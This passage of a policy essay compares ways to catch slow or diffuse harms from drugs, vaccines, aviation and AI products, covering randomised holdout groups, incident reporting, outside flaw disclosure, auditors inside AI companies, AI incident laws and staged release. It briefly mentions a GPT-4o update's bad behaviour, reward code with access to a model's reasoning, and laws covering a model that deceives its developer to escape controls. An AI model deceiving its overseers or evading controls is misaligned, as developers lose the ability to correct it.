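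Comparing random groups of users can also reveal slow effects of software. In 2015 Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang described experiments at Google, where showing more advertisements raised revenue in the short term. They kept randomly chosen users on different amounts of advertising for months and found that people who saw more or worse advertisements learned to ignore them. Google then halved the advertising on mobile searches. But this harm also threatened Google's revenue. A company has less reason to run such a long experiment when only its users would suffer.

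The group left out can be small. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and the developer withholds a new feature from 1% of them. By the formula used earlier for common illnesses, a million people are enough to detect a 3% rise in an illness with a background rate of 1%. (The formula roughly applies because chance matters little in the much larger group.) But the developer would have to find out who fell ill, which chat logs don't record. The people left out may also switch to a rival product, or suffer from the feature indirectly, as people who corresponded with the fictional email tool's users did. Randomising whole schools or towns reduces this indirect exposure but requires more people.

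Volunteers are a poor substitute for a random group. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and said it might add an opt-in "alpha" phase. People who opt in can report strange replies, but they differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would repeat the mistake of the early hormone studies. Good results from a small version of a programme aren't enough either. No Lean Season failed a second randomised trial at a larger scale.

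### Searching medical records

Doctors leave most side effects unreported, so some health agencies look for them in medical records. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on the records of several large American health care organisations, lets researchers check for chosen illnesses every week. They used it to monitor a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, which the FDA had approved in 2005. Many healthy toddlers have seizures when they have a fever, so a doctor could not tell which seizures the vaccine had caused. The researchers compared children who received the combined vaccine with children who received two separate injections on the same day, and found about one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses of the combined vaccine. The government's vaccine advisers stopped recommending the combined vaccine over separate injections in February 2008, within two and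 a half years of its approval.

Checking records can also ease concern about a suspected flaw, though sometimes wrongly. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in the United States in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. All blood thinners can cause bleeding, and doctors tend to report the side effects of new drugs more readily than those of old ones. When the FDA searched insurance records, it found more bleeding among new users of warfarin, the older alternative, than among new users of dabigatran. But a more careful FDA study of about 134,000 older patients, published in 2015, found that those on dabigatran had about a third as many brain haemorrhages as those on warfarin, but 28% more serious bleeding from the gut.

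Searching records is much faster than waiting for reports, but somebody has to choose which illnesses to search for. Patients in ordinary care also don't receive their drugs at random. And Americans often change insurers, so it is hard to follow one person for the twenty years some cancers take to appear.

### Reporting without blame

In the 1970s, pilots at one airline often knew about dangers that pilots at other airlines had never heard of. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after a misunderstanding between the crew and air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

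The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. A year later NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them, and the FAA generally does not punish an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. The scheme has grown to roughly 100,000 reports a year.

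Flying has become far safer since then, but aircraft, training and warning systems have also improved, and nobody can say how much of the increase in safety came from the reports. A report also doesn't guarantee a response. In November 2018, between the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an American captain used the scheme to complain that the plane's manual was badly inadequate, but airlines kept flying the model until the second crash.

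Hospitals also have reporting systems, but these have been less successful. In 2012 inspectors at the US health department estimated that the systems captured only 14% of the events in which hospital care harmed Medicare patients. Staff had not realised that most of the others should be reported. Protection from blame helps when people know that something went wrong, as a pilot does after nearly hitting a mountain.

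### Letting outsiders report flaws in AI

Many people outside AI companies find flaws, but they may have nobody to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and more than thirty colleagues, argues that researchers who probe a model risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, and that a company warned about a flaw has no routine way to warn others. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and company programmes that accept reports of more than security bugs. It also calls for a central body to pass each report to every developer whose model may be affected, since rival models often share flaws.

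The proposal borrows from computer security, where there is some evidence that disclosure works. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing the details. In 2021 makers took 52 days on average to fix a flaw, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Other changes in the industry may have contributed, but a public deadline gives a company a reason to fix flaws quickly.

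The method is less certain to work for slow harms. A researcher can demonstrate a security flaw by exploiting it, and the maker can check the result within minutes. Someone who suspects that a chatbot is making teenagers lonelier has no such demonstration to include in a report. Longpre and colleagues' scheme would still help if companies answered such reports by releasing data that only they hold.

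### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some flaws can't be seen from outside an organization. Nobody outside Anthropic could have seen that its reward code had access to the model's reasoning, and METR began investigating at OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues had called for rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices.

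On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators would have the same access as employees, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine models during training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that Amodei did not call for an end to training. He wanted evaluators to confirm that companies were taking enough time to make their models safe.

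The pledges are too recent to have a track record, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that employee-level access will achieve more if the company can't choose or dismiss its evaluators. Factories there had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. The factories chose and paid these auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, Esther Duflo and her colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited polluted less.

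An evaluator may also find that a company follows its rules when the rules themselves are too weak. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary by thezvi, objects that Amodei's position holds only if careful operation and moderate caution are enough to make the risks acceptable. Finding that everyone at Anthropic follows procedure would not answer that objection.

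### What the law makes companies report

Lawmakers have begun to require AI companies to report some incidents. This was the position in December 2026:

| Law | Events to report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the event | Applies since August 2025; the European Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
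| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | The same | 15 days in general; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach | Little practical effect yet, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53, developers of the largest models | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
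| New York's RAISE Act, developers of the largest models | Much like California's | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Few of the accidents in the earlier cases would qualify. DES injured thousands of people, but one at a time and over decades. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which physically hurt nobody, might not qualify either.

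The European definition is wider. It includes harm that a system causes indirectly, and its reference to fundamental rights could cover discrimination like that caused by the software that ranked American patients by cost. The voluntary code for general-purpose models also mentions mental health. But a company only has to report an incident once it knows about it and sees a probable link to its model. If a chatbot raises the rate of psychosis by a tenth, no single case will show the link, and if students learn less, there may be no event that anyone would call an incident.

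These laws can therefore shorten the response lag, but they do little about the detection lag for slow or diffuse harms. Drug companies must regularly send European regulators reviews of all their safety data, even when no injury has raised concern. A similar duty for AI companies would work better for slow harms, but only if the companies also had to collect data on their users' health or learning.

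### What delay costs

None of these remedies requires a company to delay a useful product for long, but some flaws would take years of testing to find, and people can die waiting for the product. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies learn what is dangerous largely by trial and error. If regulators forbid every trial that might go wrong, people never make the small mistakes that would teach them how to avoid large ones. Most safety measures also carry some danger, so removing the danger may remove the protection too. Wildavsky added that new technology makes societies richer, and that richer societies cope better when things go wrong. He accepted that people should try to prevent dangers that are likely and well understood, but for uncertain dangers he generally preferred to build up the ability to recover.

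The political theorist Robert Goodin objected, when writing about nuclear power, that trial and error is suitable only if errors are small, quickly recognised and correctable. The GPT-4o update roughly met those conditions, but asbestos did not. By the time anyone learned of the danger from the first cases of mesothelioma, the fibres were in buildings all over the world.

Critics of drug regulation have tried to count the deaths that delay causes. Dale Gieringer estimated in 1985 that slow approval by the FDA caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, while its strictness compared with other countries saved 5,000 to 10,000 people from harm. The first range is wide because it depends heavily on assumptions about what each drug would have done. Critics also cited practolol, which the pharmacologist William Wardell thought could save 10,000 Americans a year after heart attacks. British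 doctors had prescribed it since 1970, but by the mid-1970s they had found that it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied a 1992 American law that sped up drug approvals by charging companies fees to pay for more reviewers. They estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from earlier access to drugs, and lost at most about 56,000 from drugs that later proved unsafe. The comparison favours speed, but it counts harm only from drugs that left the market for safety reasons. A drug that slightly raised the rate of heart attacks without anyone noticing would count only as a benefit.

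### How many alarms were false?

Caution is also wasted if most warnings are wrong. The editors of the European Environment Agency's first collection of case studies invited industry representatives to suggest examples of needless precautions, but found none that were suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched systematically for such examples in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013).

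They searched the literature, interviewed experts, and listed 88 cases that somebody had described as overregulation or a false alarm. They counted a case as false only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave high confidence, at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Four cases passed:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it wrongly expected a crop disease to return.
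- In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- From 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that officials believed could cause cancer in people.
- The FDA was reluctant to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that had never led to regulation, cases in which critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or choices between two risks. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid justified precautions.

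The result is striking because most of their cases came from four works about supposedly exaggerated scares, including one by Wildavsky, where a high share of false alarms would be expected. But it is hard to generalise, because the 88 cases are a collection of disputes and can't show what share of all precautionary rules was unnecessary. The definition also leaves out harmful scares that governments resisted. The false claim that a vaccine caused autism led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, but this scare doesn't count because no government restricted its use. Some false alarms may also go unrecognised, because a product that regulators keep off the market may never build up the safety record that would show it was safe.

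The earlier invented example, in which 99 of 107 warnings were false, is compatible with this finding. The example includes every warning, while Hansen and Tickner examined the much smaller number that led to regulation. If officials investigate warnings before acting on them, they should rule out most of the false ones.

The swine flu case also shows that the choice is seldom between full action and none. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others thought distribution would then take too long, as it had in 1957. The government vaccinated 40 million people, and the programme caused some deaths. American authorities took a middle course in a dispute over nitrites, preservatives that prevent botulism but can form cancer-causing compounds. They lowered the permitted amount and required an additive that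 blocks the harmful reaction.

### Does it help not to know the difficulties?

The economist Albert Hirschman made a bolder argument against trying to foresee every problem. After studying 11 World Bank projects, he concluded in 1967 that planners underestimate the difficulties ahead and their ability to solve them. He argued that these errors offset each other, so planners start worthwhile projects they would otherwise have avoided. He called this the "hiding hand". His best-known example was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. Soon after it opened, 85% of the bamboo it relied on flowered and died. The managers found other supplies, but they would probably never have built the mill if they had known the bamboo would die.

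Flyvbjerg, in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016), tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries. If Hirschman was right, benefits should typically exceed the forecasts by more than costs do. On average, this didn't happen in any of the eight types of project. Railways, for example, cost 40% more than planned and attracted 34% fewer passengers. Flyvbjerg found the opposite of Hirschman's pattern in 80% of projects. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), which he wrote with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, links this outcome to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take.

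The test has weaknesses. Classifying a single project requires figures for both costs and benefits, and Flyvbjerg had both for only 327 projects. He also measured benefits by use in the first year, which may underrate a railway that attracts passengers slowly.

Three critics replied. Lepenies (2018) argued that a statistical test was the wrong way to judge a qualitative idea. Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, admitted that Hirschman had argued his case poorly but thought Flyvbjerg had dismissed it too quickly. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, offered new data from 161 World Bank projects, in which the hiding hand was four times as common as the planning fallacy.

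In his reply, *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) identified two serious faults in Ika's analysis. Ika had relied on project supervisors' memories, and had counted scores of 1 to 3 on a seven-point scale as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so random answers would have produced 57% successes. Even by Ika's figures, the planning fallacy occurred in only 3% of projects, which puts the hiding hand at about 12%, far from typical.

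*A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) provides better evidence for Hirschman. It compares forecast and actual results for 43 dams and finds the helpful pattern in 14 (33%) and the harmful one in 9 (21%). A lead that large would arise by chance about one time in five if the two patterns were equally common. The financial results are more persuasive, since the first group gained $11.3 billion and the second lost $2.3 billion. The hiding hand may well be more common among dams than among railways.

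But all of this concerns difficulties that the people running a project can't overlook. When the bamboo died, the managers had to find more or close the mill. Arsenic didn't stop the tube wells from pumping, so nobody had to solve the problem. People can't apply their ingenuity to a hidden harm until somebody is hurt and somebody else works out why.

### Setting the pace of release

Releasing a treatment to most people while withholding it from a random few can save more lives than either testing it longer or releasing it to everyone at once, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 5% chance of a flaw that would kill 4,000 people a year. If everyone gets it immediately and the flaw takes five years to find and remove, the expected toll is 5% of 20,000, or 1,000 deaths. Delaying release for another year of testing would also result in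 1,000 deaths, so it would be no better even if it were certain to find the flaw. Now suppose that everyone gets the treatment except a random 5%, and that the comparison exposes any flaw within a year. About 50 people die because they were left out. A flaw would kill 3,800 people in that year, and the 5% chance of one adds 190 expected deaths. The total is 240, about a quarter of the toll under either of the other plans.

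The rule of three gives a way to choose the size of each step when the harm is rare and distinctive. If n people have used a product for at least as long as the latency and none has suffered the harm, the highest plausible rate is 3/n. Expanding to g times as many people would then injure at most about

gn × 3/n = 3g

people. The starting number cancels out. A developer that expands tenfold at each step risks about 30 injuries in the next stage, and one that only doubles risks about six. How many injuries are tolerable depends on how serious they are. For common illnesses, the developer needs a comparison group instead of a clean record.

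Latency sets the length of each step. Going from 1,000 users to 100 million takes five tenfold steps. If the harm would appear within a month, that means five months of waiting, a modest price for most products. If it would take three years, the wait is 15 years, and few useful products could justify it. What to do then depends on reversibility, both of the release and of the injury:

| | Harm would appear quickly | Harm would appear slowly |
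|---|---|---|
| **Easy to withdraw** | Expand in steps of days or weeks, and restore the old version at the first clear sign of trouble | Release, but leave out a random group until the latency has passed, and keep dated records and old versions |
| **Hard to withdraw** | Complete each step, including the follow-up, before starting the next | Stay small enough that society could recover, until there is strong evidence about how the product could cause harm |

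An ordinary chatbot update belongs in the top left, and a homework assistant in the top right. Publishing a model's weights belongs in the bottom row, because the developer can't recall the copies. A chemical like a CFC belongs in the bottom right. A product can move down the table as people come to depend on it, so a developer should judge it by how hard it will be to withdraw when the harm appears. If the injuries are fatal or permanent, smaller steps are justified even for a product that is easy to withdraw.

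The faster a project grows, the more urgent it is to catch flaws early, because more people are exposed before a flaw is found and fixed. The developer can limit new users, detect flaws faster, or decide openly that the benefits justify the exposure. A company that limits growth on its own may lose customers to a less careful rival, which is one argument for common standards.

The hardest quantity to estimate is how long harm from an unidentified flaw will take to appear. Developers can at least list the kinds of harm that seem plausible and estimate the delay for each. For DES, if that list had included the children's health as adults, decades of follow-up would have been needed.
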